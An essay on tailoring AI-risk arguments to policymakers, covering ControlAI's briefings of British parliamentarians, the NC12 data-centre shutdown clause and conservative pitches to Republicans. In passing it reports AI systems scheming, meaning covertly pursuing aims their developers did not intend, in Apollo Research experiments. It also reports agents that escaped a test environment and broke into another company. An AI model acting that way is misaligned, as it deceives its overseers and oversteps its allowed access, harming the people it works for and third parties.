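# Tailoring AI risk arguments to individual policymakers

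## What it means to tailor an argument to one official

In political advocacy, tailoring means choosing an argument, a speaker or a request to suit a particular person or group. Lobbyists for every sort of cause do it. Organisations that worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up because a fairly small number of ministers, legislators and advisers decide how governments treat the technology. In the advocates' experience, many of those people have never had a serious conversation about its gravest dangers.

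Some companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Beyond fraud, bias and lost jobs, AI risk advocates fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Some of them argue that advanced AI could kill all humans, which they call extinction risk. Other researchers, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, disagree. An official hearing the argument for the first time therefore has to judge a forecast that specialists dispute, and will do so partly on the basis of long-held beliefs about government, markets and human nature.

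An open letter gives everyone the same message. A message for a group starts from what its members tend to care about. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie (2026) would like to see published scenarios of the AI future that each address a different constituency, such as national security, labour or European competitiveness. A message for one person may be a memo that only one adviser sees. Ségerie co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a think tank, and in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) he says that 70% of its work is invisible, consisting of private memos and letters written for one policymaker at a time. An individual memo can allow for a conservative whose views differ from those of most conservatives. It also takes more work, since somebody has to find out what that person thinks.

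### The steps of the practice

Tailoring an argument starts with identifying who can decide a matter or block it, which depends on the country. In Britain, the prime minister comes from the legislature and backbenchers can force a government to act, so ControlAI, a campaign group, briefs members of Parliament there. In France, Ségerie argues, the president's office, the prime minister's office and a few ministries settle most questions about AI, while the European Union has already legislated through its AI Act. He would rather talk to the two or three people in the executive who matter than try to persuade a parliament, though he admits that an election can end access to a minister's adviser.

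The advocate then compiles a record of what each official has said and done, including speeches, votes, bills and questions in committee. Ségerie would add what the official is working on that month, which an advocate usually learns by asking.

The advocate tries to use the official's record to describe the official's worldview and political constraints separately. The worldview consists of general beliefs about human nature, government, markets, technology and other countries that the official uses to judge a new claim. Political constraints are things outside those beliefs that limit what the official can do, such as party leadership, voters, donors, legal powers or time. A constraint is easy to mistake for a belief because a no vote looks the same in the record whether the legislator thinks the danger is imaginary or is following party orders.

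It makes sense to choose the frame, the messenger and the request only after that. A frame presents an issue in a way that makes some considerations count more than others, for example by treating AI as a matter of national security. The choice of frame has an ethical limit. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* insists that the link between AI safety and the official's own priority must be genuine, and that an advocate should not disguise a safety policy as serving some other goal. For officials who care about growth and innovation, the article suggests support for technologies that might reduce the danger, such as AI that speeds up vaccine development and so helps against pathogens engineered with AI.

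The messenger, meaning the person who delivers the argument, can come from outside the organisation. Ségerie describes events where a group called AI Safety Connect invited policymakers to hear from researchers who speak far more bluntly than most think tanks would, including Roman Yampolskiy, who regards catastrophe as almost certain. Ségerie says some of the policymakers left shaken, but he doesn't say whether they did anything about it.

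The ask is the specific action that the advocate requests. In *Our current big stupid*, volunteers with a good record of reaching policymakers describe getting a reply, continuing the correspondence until it leads to a meeting, then sending more information and proposing particular motions, debates or votes. The ask has to be something the official can do. Ségerie says people with power generally cannot sign public statements, so a request for a signature suits a backbencher better than a minister. He also thinks that campaigners who insist on a moratorium on AI development sometimes neglect smaller requests that a government might grant, such as mandatory incident reporting.

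A briefing here is a private meeting in which advocates or experts explain an issue to an official or staff. Ségerie began by treating each briefing as his only chance, delivering his talking points regardless of what the other person needed. He calls this the bazooka and still thinks it is tolerable in a parliament with hundreds of members, but it can ruin the relationship where three or four connected people matter. He now prefers to begin as a "useful assistant" who listens and sends short notes on whatever is puzzling the official, sometimes on a subject far from extinction risk. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the advocate's real concern, and by then will trust the answer. The danger is that the advocate never raises the risks, and Ségerie concedes that an adviser who keeps quiet about them for too long becomes a sycophant.

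Ségerie cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small amount. He infers that half an hour with a minister's busy chief of staff will achieve almost nothing unless other people repeat the message. The inference is loose, because a chief of staff differs from a householder in nearly every way that might matter, but it is still a reason not to count meetings as successes.

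The last step is to check what the official then does. Ségerie's main measure is how often official documents that will change policy cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already found acceptable, so a high count may show how far the advocate has adapted to them. A reader who works in the French AI field, commenting on *The invisible side of AI governance*, doubts that anyone can attribute such outcomes to one organisation. The reader adds that private advocacy has no correction loop, because nobody outside the meeting can criticise a bad briefing, and that where only a handful of people decide, one clumsy organisation may cause all the others to lose access without ever learning why.

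### Describing a worldview

Advocates need a way to sort an official's beliefs by how likely they are to change. The Advocacy Coalition Framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published in 1988, offers one. They built it to explain policy conflicts, at first mostly over American energy and the environment, in which people with shared beliefs work together for a decade or more. Scholars in many countries have since applied, criticised and revised it, as Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025) recount in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*.

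Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, arrange beliefs in three tiers:

- Deep core beliefs are general assumptions about human nature, the priority of liberty or equality, whose welfare counts for more, and the proper role of government and markets. They come largely from childhood and are very difficult to change.
- Policy core beliefs apply those assumptions across a whole field, such as water policy in California. They include views on how serious the field's problems are and what causes them, and they too are very hard to change.
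- Secondary beliefs concern narrower matters: the detailed rules of a programme, its budget, the causes of a problem in one locality. They should give way more easily, since it takes less evidence and fewer people's agreement to change them.

Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe these beliefs as shortcuts that people with limited attention use to interpret new information, so two officials can read the same laboratory result and disagree more than they did before. Sabatier and Weible also describe the "devil shift", the tendency of people in a policy fight to see their opponents as more wicked and more powerful than they probably are. Advocates are prone to this too, so one who has profiled an official as an enemy should perhaps check the profile.

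Beliefs in one tier do not strictly determine beliefs in another, which leaves room for tailoring. American conservatives generally prefer market solutions, but Sabatier and Weible note that some see water pollution as a market failure and accept much more government intervention there than elsewhere. Around Lake Tahoe, people who disagree about whether to develop land or preserve it might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe. An advocate who follows these examples looks for a specific problem or rule on which the official can support action without changing their view of government.

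A belief in extinction risk is a judgement about how serious the problems of a whole field are, which would make it a policy core belief and therefore hard to change. But Sabatier and Weible distinguish mature policy fields, in which agencies and interest groups have specialised for a long time, from nascent ones, and AI policy is young. Many officials may have firm deep core beliefs but hardly any settled view of AI, and it is presumably easier to help someone form a view than to change one. That advantage will shrink as the parties take positions on AI.

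In 1969, the American political scientist Alexander George proposed a more personal set of questions. He revised an earlier study of Soviet leaders by Nathan Leites into ten questions about a political leader's beliefs, which he called the leader's "operational code". Five are about the nature of politics, such as whether political life is basically harmony or conflict and how far anyone can predict or control the future. The other five are about how to act in it, including how to choose goals, time an action and limit its risks. George thought the answers shaped how a leader saw a situation and the options in it, but did not determine the leader's decisions. These beliefs also affect how an official responds to arguments about AI. A minister who thinks conflict between states is permanent will find a proposal for an international treaty naive until somebody explains how governments would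 verify it. A forecast of superintelligence by a given year will mean little to a minister who thinks the future is unknowable, but the case for preparing for surprises might mean a good deal.

### Ségerie's stages, and the 100 to 1,000 people

Ségerie describes an official's progress as a pipeline of four levels. In his definitions "x-risks" is short for existential risks, dangers such as human extinction:

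- Level 0: the official is "aware that serious people think there's a big problem", without necessarily agreeing with them.
- Level 1: he or she has become "convinced of AI x-risks".
- Level 2: the official is "engaged", which for Ségerie means "actively pushing for existential safety".
- Level 3: the official is a "champion", who goes on pushing "even at some cost" or with nobody alongside.

Ségerie reports that his median meeting with a senior policymaker starts below even Level 0, and he estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums have not reached it. He counts roughly three members of the United States Congress at Level 3.

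The scale places convinced officials at Level 1 whether they stay silent or share their concern on television. A reader of the essay proposed eight levels instead, from "clueless" to a champion who brings other politicians along, with separate levels for "privately concerned" and "publicly concerned", and Ségerie agreed with the change. Even the longer scale suggests an order that officials do not always follow, since a legislator can support an AI safety bill to please a colleague without having moved up the scale at all.

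Ségerie applies the pipeline to a small population. He estimates that about 100 people worldwide set the direction of AI policy, and that about 1,000 more surround them as staff, cabinet advisers, think-tank researchers and leading journalists. He argues that winning requires a large fraction of them to understand the problem. He doesn't aim only at presidents because, in his view, a president holds roughly the average of his advisers' views, and a law depends on the official who drafts it and the office that enforces it. Sabatier and Weible similarly count specialist researchers and journalists among the participants in a policy field. Ségerie's figures are guesses from experience. He gives no list of names to support them, and at one point allows that the surrounding group might number 10,000 for those who cannot get near the top.

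Ségerie also estimates that a majority of this group have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and that this is the main reason they are not worried. Part of his evidence is a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The count covers who met the officials, but not what they discussed. Ségerie reports a different explanation from Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, who thinks people in global policy circles have heard of artificial general intelligence but dismiss it as an American imperialist construct. The difference matters because a first conversation may help someone who has never had one, but will do little for someone who has already rejected the idea. Ségerie replies that distrust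 of the messenger is a reason to send advocates who are independent of American laboratories. This conclusion favours organisations like his own, and he discloses that he runs a think tank that does this work and tells readers to discount what he says accordingly.

### One legislator, two diagnoses

Helen Marsh is an invented legislator who sits on her chamber's technology committee. She distrusts new regulators and thinks the main danger is a rival state's progress in AI. Last year she called talk of AI catastrophe science fiction and voted against a bill that would have required developers to report serious incidents. The bill has come back, and an advocate wants her vote.

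If Marsh meant what she said, the obstacle is a belief, and she is an opponent to persuade. Her distrust of regulators is deep core, so the advocate does not argue with it. The advocate might begin with her worry about the rival state, then ask whether either country could control a system that its own developers do not fully understand. A retired general would probably make a better messenger than a campaigner. Concrete evidence helps more than speculation. Ségerie now uses a paper on "agentic misalignment" in all his presentations to policymakers, and considers it the best demonstration that leading AI models could be dangerously out of line with human intentions. The first request should be small, perhaps a second meeting or a question to a minister, because a vote for the bill would require her to have changed her mind already.

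Suppose instead that Marsh has since read the evidence and told a colleague in private that it frightens her, but her party's leaders oppose the bill and a large AI company employs people in her district. Showing her more evidence would not help, and might suggest that nobody had listened to her. She is already an ally, and she needs help supporting the bill. A co-sponsor from her own party would make it easier for her to vote yes, as would a version of the bill that sends reports to an existing agency. Ségerie gives a real example from CeSIA, which uses a poll to show political advisers that they can push a measure without political risk. French respondents in the poll favoured "red lines" for AI by nine to one, across parties. If the party's leaders will not change their position, the advocate might ask Marsh for something they do not control, such as an introduction to the colleague who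 does decide.

Advocates can also work on the constraint from outside, by building pressure among voters. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* describes a direct route into an office, earning the trust of staff, and an indirect one, in which public awareness grows until constituents bring their concerns to the office. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that politicians respond to what they think their constituents want. If enough of Marsh's constituents demand the bill, she may vote for it under either diagnosis, possibly without changing her opinion of extinction risk.

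It takes some care to tell whether an official is unconvinced or constrained, because one who thinks the argument is nonsense can avoid saying so by blaming her party. The advocate can test this by asking Marsh what would have to change for her to support the bill, and then seeing what she does if it changes. The two descriptions may also overlap, since Marsh may be half convinced and half constrained, or may have let her beliefs drift towards what her party finds convenient.

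### Belief, public stance, vote and policy

Advocates often report any good news from an official as "progress", a word that covers four different outcomes, including changed beliefs and public stances. A changed belief is a change in what the official privately thinks is true. Others can only infer it from what the official says in confidence or does when there is nothing to gain. A public stance is a statement, signature or speech that puts the official on record as holding a position. It is easy to verify, and the official may face consequences for abandoning it, but it doesn't reliably show what the official believes. Marsh could sign a statement because a friend asked her to, and ministers generally can't sign one even if they are badly worried.

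A vote is a recorded choice on a particular text. Legislative advocates usually want a vote in the end, though it is weak evidence of motive. A policy changes when the state requires or does something different. Even many votes may not achieve this, because a bill may fail in the other chamber, or become law and go unenforced, as Ségerie fears could happen to parts of the AI Act. Policy can also change without a vote, such as when a ministry rewrites a rule.

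Policy change is the outcome advocates care about most and the hardest to attribute to a conversation. The 1999 version of the Advocacy Coalition Framework included the hypothesis that major policy change requires a shock from outside the field, such as a new governing coalition or a shift in public opinion. By 2007, Sabatier and Weible had added two other paths, a shock from within the field and a negotiated agreement between the rival sides. If they are right, an official who changes a policy a few months after a briefing may well be responding to something that happened in between.

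## Briefing British parliamentarians on extinction risk

ControlAI began meeting British parliamentarians in late 2024 to warn them that superintelligence could cause human extinction. It started without contacts in Parliament. Its staff and supporters have since published enough to trace the campaign from the first emails to an amendment to a government bill.

Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, describes the period up to mid-May 2025 in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Just over a third of the lawmakers she briefed sat in the House of Commons and about as many in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber. The rest belonged to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

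### Approach, briefing and request

García Martínez first looked for members with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to members with no connection to ControlAI, and more of them agreed to meet than she expected. When they didn't answer, she wrote again, because she thought a busy office deals with whatever is at the top of the inbox. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

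She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for basic tasks. One staffer told her it was "only good for chicken recipes". Few of the parliamentarians had anyone to research AI for them. An MP typically has three to five staff, most of whom work on constituents' problems, and some peers have none.

The briefing lasted about 45 minutes. García Martínez recommends opening with a 2023 statement in which scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. An adviser who simply asserts the risk has to prove it on the spot, and she doesn't think she has the standing to do that alone. She hands over the list of signatories, which includes the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so that the warning in effect comes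 from them.

She then explains that such people worry because developers train an AI system on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and understand little of what goes on inside it. She illustrates loss of control with experiments by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, on models that scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. She also argues that AI companies should have to demonstrate safety, just as engineers must show that a bridge will bear its load and drug companies must run trials before they sell anything. A listener who rejects this argument must think those other rules excessive or think AI is different, perhaps because they regard extinction from AI as speculative, unlike a bridge collapse.

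ControlAI then asks the member to sign a statement. lgonza and another member of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, reproduce the full text in their comparison of the campaign with eight others. The statement has three short paragraphs. In the first, signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". In the second, they praise specialised AI for benefiting growth, science and public services, and warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

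*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), published on LabourList, quotes that promise from the Labour Party's manifesto. A Labour member could therefore sign to ask their own party to keep its word, and a Conservative could sign out of concern for national security. ControlAI also wants a ban on superintelligence, but the statement does not mention one.

### What varied between meetings

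Every member received the same statement and central claim. García Martínez advises keeping about 80% of a pitch constant and using the other 20% to try new arguments and examples. She prefers to test these on staffers, who ask more questions than their employers and are more open about what they haven't understood.

She advises other advocates to learn about a member's role in Parliament and in their party, current campaigns and involvement with AI before a meeting. Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, makes this easy because anyone can search it by speaker and keyword. She gives no example of choosing one argument over another because of something she found in Hansard.

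Most of the adaptation García Martínez describes happened during the conversation. One parliamentarian, having heard about the risks, said that a company's board would stop an unacceptably dangerous system: "That is what boards are for!" This objection rested on a belief about how companies govern themselves, so more evidence about AI would not have answered it. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, and says most people quickly see that they don't. She advises asking similar questions of anyone who says vaguely that a disaster "won't happen", since the claim usually rests on an unspoken assumption.

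When members suspected company heads of exaggerating the danger to attract investors, García Martínez pointed to Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares. Some members thought a country that could not clean up social media had no hope of controlling superintelligence. She replied that nobody can uninvent a technology once it is out, so the time to act is before release. For members who follow public opinion, she cited a ControlAI and YouGov poll in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them. One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask what he or she could do about the problem, and García Martínez has since tried to mention practical next steps earlier.

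After more than 140 briefings, García Martínez said that a member's party had mattered less than she would have predicted. Meetings differed more according to whether the member had a background in computer science or had worked on other coordination problems, such as environmental ones. A related piece of legislation or a child working in technology could also make a difference, and even seniority sometimes affected a meeting more than party did.

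If she is right, advocates who prepare one pitch for Conservatives and another for Labour are sorting members by the wrong characteristic, at least in Britain. But her finding is an impression of how meetings felt, and similar meetings could still end in different decisions. Testing it would require knowing how many members of each party were briefed and what share signed. She also formed this impression when British parties had barely taken sides on superintelligence.

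She thinks changing the message to please a party is dishonest as well as unwise. ControlAI's results provide little evidence about tailoring, since the briefings were mostly the same and nobody recorded which members heard which examples. They are better evidence of how well a nearly uniform message can work when a skilled person delivers it and answers questions.

### The number who signed

When ControlAI first showed its statement to several staffers and MPs, they predicted nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". By mid-May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the campaign. In December, City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported more than 100 parliamentary backers, led by figures including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the former environment minister Zac Goldsmith. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti,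 writing as Andrea (2026), put the total at more than 110 by January 2026 and said about half of the British lawmakers the group briefed went on to sign.

According to lgonza, there were 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two chambers, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, with about three full-time staff doing the work.

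The prediction was plainly wrong. It is harder to say whether the word put anyone off, because ControlAI used only one text, with no milder version for comparison.

lgonza puts the conversion rate at about 48.5%. The calculation takes the politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign, and asks what share of them then signed. It leaves out anyone who signed by email without a meeting, or who signed in person before the meeting began. This is a sensible rule, since counting people who had already agreed would flatter the briefing. However, lgonza does not give the two numbers behind the percentage. If each of 160 meetings had been with a different member who had not yet signed, the rate would yield about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must then have come from people who signed without a meeting or before one.

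The rise from one in three to nearly one in two may mean that the briefings improved. It may also reflect follow-up, because a member briefed in March 2025 who signed in November would raise the later figure. Members approached later could also see more colleagues on the list, which may have made them more willing to sign. It is also unclear whether ControlAI calculated both fractions the same way.

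None of these rates would apply to Parliament as a whole. ControlAI says it approached all British lawmakers, but lgonza's figures imply that roughly nine in ten have never had a briefing. Those who accept a 45-minute briefing on extinction from AI are probably more curious or worried about it than those who ignore the email. Asking each member for introductions may strengthen this bias, since people tend to recommend like-minded colleagues.

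There is no comparison group either. This matters less for judging whether the campaign produced the signatures, because hardly anyone would have signed ControlAI's statement without being approached by ControlAI or its supporters. It matters more for judging how much a meeting added to simply asking members to sign. Some members signed without a meeting, and lgonza credits emails from constituents with about five to ten signatures. ControlAI could have learned more by sending the statement alone to randomly chosen members and offering the others a briefing, although Parliament may be too small for such a trial to detect a modest difference.

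García Martínez is right to value the signatures above compliments, because signatures are public stances and parliamentarians are usually too polite to criticize a meeting to a visitor's face. The signatures are weaker evidence of what members believe, because the sentence about extinction describes what experts have said. A member who privately finds the idea far-fetched could sign it truthfully because he or she wants AI companies regulated. The 20 public statements on extinction risk from superintelligence that lgonza attributes to the briefings are better evidence of belief, at least where members chose their own words. Some briefings very likely changed minds, since several members had never heard the argument before, but nobody measured their beliefs before and after.

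### The comparison with eight campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They chose well-known, relatively successful campaigns that differed in cause, method and size.

| Campaign | Who committed | Period | Staff on parliamentary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | about 3 |
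| People's Pledge (referendum on EU membership) | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | about 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs, by signing a motion | 3.5 years | 10–20 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 80 now, over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 Conservative MPs | about 3 years | 0.5–2, informal |
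| Results UK (international development) | over 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 6–8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge | 1,152 local councillors | about 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | about 12 months | unknown |

On these figures, ControlAI gained about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 for each staff member doing parliamentary work. lgonza concludes that it was among the fastest and most efficient of the nine, and lacked the celebrity supporters, existing public sentiment and founders with inside connections that helped the others.

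The conclusion about speed is fair but depends on the starting date. lgonza counts from December 2024, whereas García Martínez has dated the first briefings to September. Counting from then would put the rate at about 75 a year, below that of the People's Pledge. The Big Ask gained about 118 MPs a year, but it asked them only to sign a parliamentary motion, which lgonza reasonably treats as a lighter commitment.

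The conclusion about efficiency is less certain. Zero Hour gained about 45 parliamentarians a year with one or two people on parliamentary work, or 22 to 45 per person. lgonza's claim that direct briefings did better holds only if Zero Hour had at least about one and a half such staff. Measured by total staff, the People's Pledge was more efficient than ControlAI, with four to six people against ControlAI's nine to fifteen, some of whom worked on publicity or on other countries. ControlAI also had the advantage of being able to cite a warning from some of the world's best-known scientists, a promise in the governing party's manifesto and its own poll, in which 79% of respondents favoured an AI regulator.

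The authors disclose that ControlAI staff co-founded Torchbearer Community, belong to it and had the chance to comment on a draft. They say they published the work openly so that readers could criticise it. They also concede that signatures are different from policy, that they cannot separate the method from ControlAI's skill in using it, and that some members might have reached similar views anyway. On the last point, they argue that ControlAI must have been the main cause because legislators outside Britain had not acknowledged extinction risk as strongly. But Britain also hosted a summit on AI safety in 2023, set up the first government institute to study the subject, and elected a party that had promised to regulate the most powerful models. The authors do not address the difference between members who accept a meeting and members who refuse. They nonetheless recommend further funding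 for ControlAI.

### Two debates and amendment NC12

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk, and Andrea credits the campaign with both. Such debates put speeches on the record and oblige a minister to reply, but they don't change the law. Individual members also went further than the statement. In February, the Labour peer Lord Hunt used *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* to call for an international agreement to halt the work.

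On 18 March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed a new clause, NC12, for the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped him draft the clause. By June it had 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent (UK Parliament, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026).

NC12 would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in one, during an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

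- a relevant computer network had suffered a security or operational compromise;
- an AI system in use at a data centre had caused or contributed to it;
- the compromise was reasonably likely to bring large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. Data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it. They could apply to the High Court for relief when officials used the related enforcement powers. The government would also have to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI".

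The clause does not contain the word "extinction". Sobel defended it in the Commons on 2 June as a matter of sovereignty, arguing that Britain could not "pull the plug" on a dangerous data centre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). So although ControlAI kept extinction in its briefings, it framed its main legislative proposal around national security. Sobel said the power would cover the development of superintelligence in British data centres as well as cyber-attacks. On a plain reading, it would not cover that development, because the emergency has to involve an AI system already available to many people in Britain or to essential services, and a developer's unreleased system would be available to neither.

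In May, Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that the government had not endorsed the clause. The Commons reached it on 16 June, and Sobel spoke in the debate, which is reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs then voted on three other proposed changes and rejected them all. The clause, NC12, is not among the votes listed in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), so its supporters never had to vote for it against the government's wishes. The bill went to the Lords, where the Conservative peer Lord Effingham said on 14 July that artificial intelligence did not appear to feature in it, according to Westminster Brief.

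In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar shutdown powers in the Lords. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, said that Britain also needed to rely less on foreign technology firms, a change that would benefit his company. Ministers rejected the proposal on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good answer to the claim that a British switch would prevent superintelligence, but a weaker one to Sobel's case of an attack running from a data centre in Britain.

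### The missing AI bill

The government's own AI bill has not appeared. In December 2025 its technology department insisted that existing rules covered AI. By September 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* still reported no movement on the legislation Labour had promised.

ControlAI wrote a bill, which Sobel introduced on 8 September with cross-party support, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, defined as AI that could seriously damage national security by subverting or displacing human authorities. This is a far larger request than the statement. But private members' bills rarely become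 law without the government's help, and Mondaq expected this one to make little progress after its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

On 19 October ministers proposed their own amendment to the cyber security bill, intended to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment is a step, but a much more modest one than a power to shut systems down. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and might outrun human control. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. That would be an international agreement, whereas the manifesto had promised a domestic law.

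Burnham's language is close to what ControlAI had been telling backbenchers for two years, and its staff had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, but this does not show that the briefings persuaded him. During the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Sabatier and Weible's account predicts that ministers will respond to such shocks. Burnham also cited the assessment of the government's AI Security Institute.

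The campaign's position in Parliament also limited what it could achieve. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI, but acknowledges that this compares industry's main activity with the one ControlAI does least. Backbenchers and peers can sign statements, hold debates and propose amendments, and ControlAI persuaded many of them to do so. It did not get a vote on NC12, and no change in government policy can yet be traced to its briefings.

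## Conservative arguments for American Republicans

ControlAI gave British politicians from every party much the same briefing. Some American advocates have instead rewritten the case for AI safety to suit Republicans, partly because few of the people who usually make it are conservatives. The company AE Studio researches alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2024 it surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists, members of a movement that studies how money and time can do the most good. Fewer than 2% identified as conservative.

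In the months before the 2024 election, AE Studio's staff pitched their arguments to members of the House task force on AI, senior congressional staff and think-tank researchers. They explained how little developers know about how their models work internally, then described security weaknesses at AI companies and Chinese theft of American technology. They held back policy proposals until the listener understood what human-level AI would mean. By their account, some listeners then suggested ideas themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute. When lawmakers asked what would solve the problem, the staff proposed a public-private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They admit that AE Studio does the kind of research such a programme would fund.

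Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, made a harsher case at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. About 1,200 people had registered, including staff from the Trump administration. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), his posted version of the speech, opens with extinction. But Miller had found that many people consider extinction too speculative or distant to worry about, so he spent most of the speech arguing that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived.

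These two cases conflict. AE Studio wants the United States to be first to build advanced AI that stays under American control. Most of Miller's arguments count against that goal too, because an obedient superintelligence would still take everyone's job.

There is no known public record of a Republican lawmaker changing position on AI after either pitch. AE Studio says several of its listeners were alarmed, but it doesn't name them or describe any bill, vote or statement that followed. Miller reports good questions and interest from conservative media. Senator Josh Hawley criticised AI at the same conference, but he was a fellow speaker, and nobody claims Miller changed his mind. AE Studio thought Donald Trump's remarks about "super duper AI" made him likely to sympathise, but by September 2026 Trump was calling AI risk a hoax, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*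 (Yáñez-Richards, 2026).

### Civilisation, religion, family and big companies

The broadest conservative argument is that AI should be kept under human control because it could otherwise destroy institutions and achievements that took centuries to build and deserve protection. AE Studio also cites Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who analysed nuclear war when most people refused to think about it, to show that planning for catastrophe has a respectable history on the right.

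The argument leaves open how to keep control. AE Studio says research will achieve it without anyone needing to slow down, whereas Miller wants governments to shut down all development of superintelligence. AE Studio's answer depends on the hope that alignment will make systems more useful. The "alignment tax" is the performance or money a developer loses by making a system safe, and AE Studio expects a Republican government to reject a large one. If the tax turns out to be large, an official who was promised that safety would help innovation has heard no reason to accept it.

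A reader of Miller's talk disputes the first premise, arguing that if the chance of nuclear war since 1960 was about 75% and humanity was merely lucky, then the present is too dangerous to preserve and superintelligence might be one way out. Most conservatives would probably find this reckless, but it shows that Miller's argument relies on the world being fairly safe without AI.

Miller argues on religious grounds that many developers have put superintelligence in the place of God, expecting it to meet every material and spiritual need. A machine cannot offer love, mercy or salvation, he argues, so anyone who builds one for that purpose is making a false god. This argument supports a ban and moral condemnation of the builders, but not safety testing, because passing tests would not change the purpose for which the machine was built. Pope Leo XIV has asked the builders of AI to "cultivate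 moral discernment", which implies that they will continue building. An official persuaded by the Pope might favour a code of ethics and see no need for a ban.

Religious arguments can also make audiences doubt the messenger's sincerity. In *Geoffrey Miller's Quick takes*, Miller asked for comments on a later appearance aimed at Trump supporters. A reader warned him that viewers would take his mention of prayer literally and doubt him once they learned he was not a believer. Miller, who calls himself an agnostic, replied that it is fine to pray when facing extinction. AE Studio advises sending genuine conservatives rather than people pretending to be conservative, and the same presumably applies to religious messengers.

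In the argument about work, artificial general intelligence means AI that could do any job at least as well as a capable person and at a competitive cost. Economists often reply that new technology creates new jobs, but Miller says AI systems would learn those jobs faster than people could. Families would then live on welfare for as long as AI companies chose to pay for it. A conservative who values the independence of the family should therefore oppose building such systems. The argument is strong if AI can do everything cheaply. If people still do some work better, or customers still want a person to do it, the unemployment Miller predicts would be a difficult transition rather than permanent, and retraining or wage support might be enough.

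Miller makes a similar claim about marriage, that the big AI companies want users to have their closest relationships with AI. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, objected that this was hardly true of any large developer except Elon Musk's xAI, and added Meta as a second exception after another reader mentioned it.

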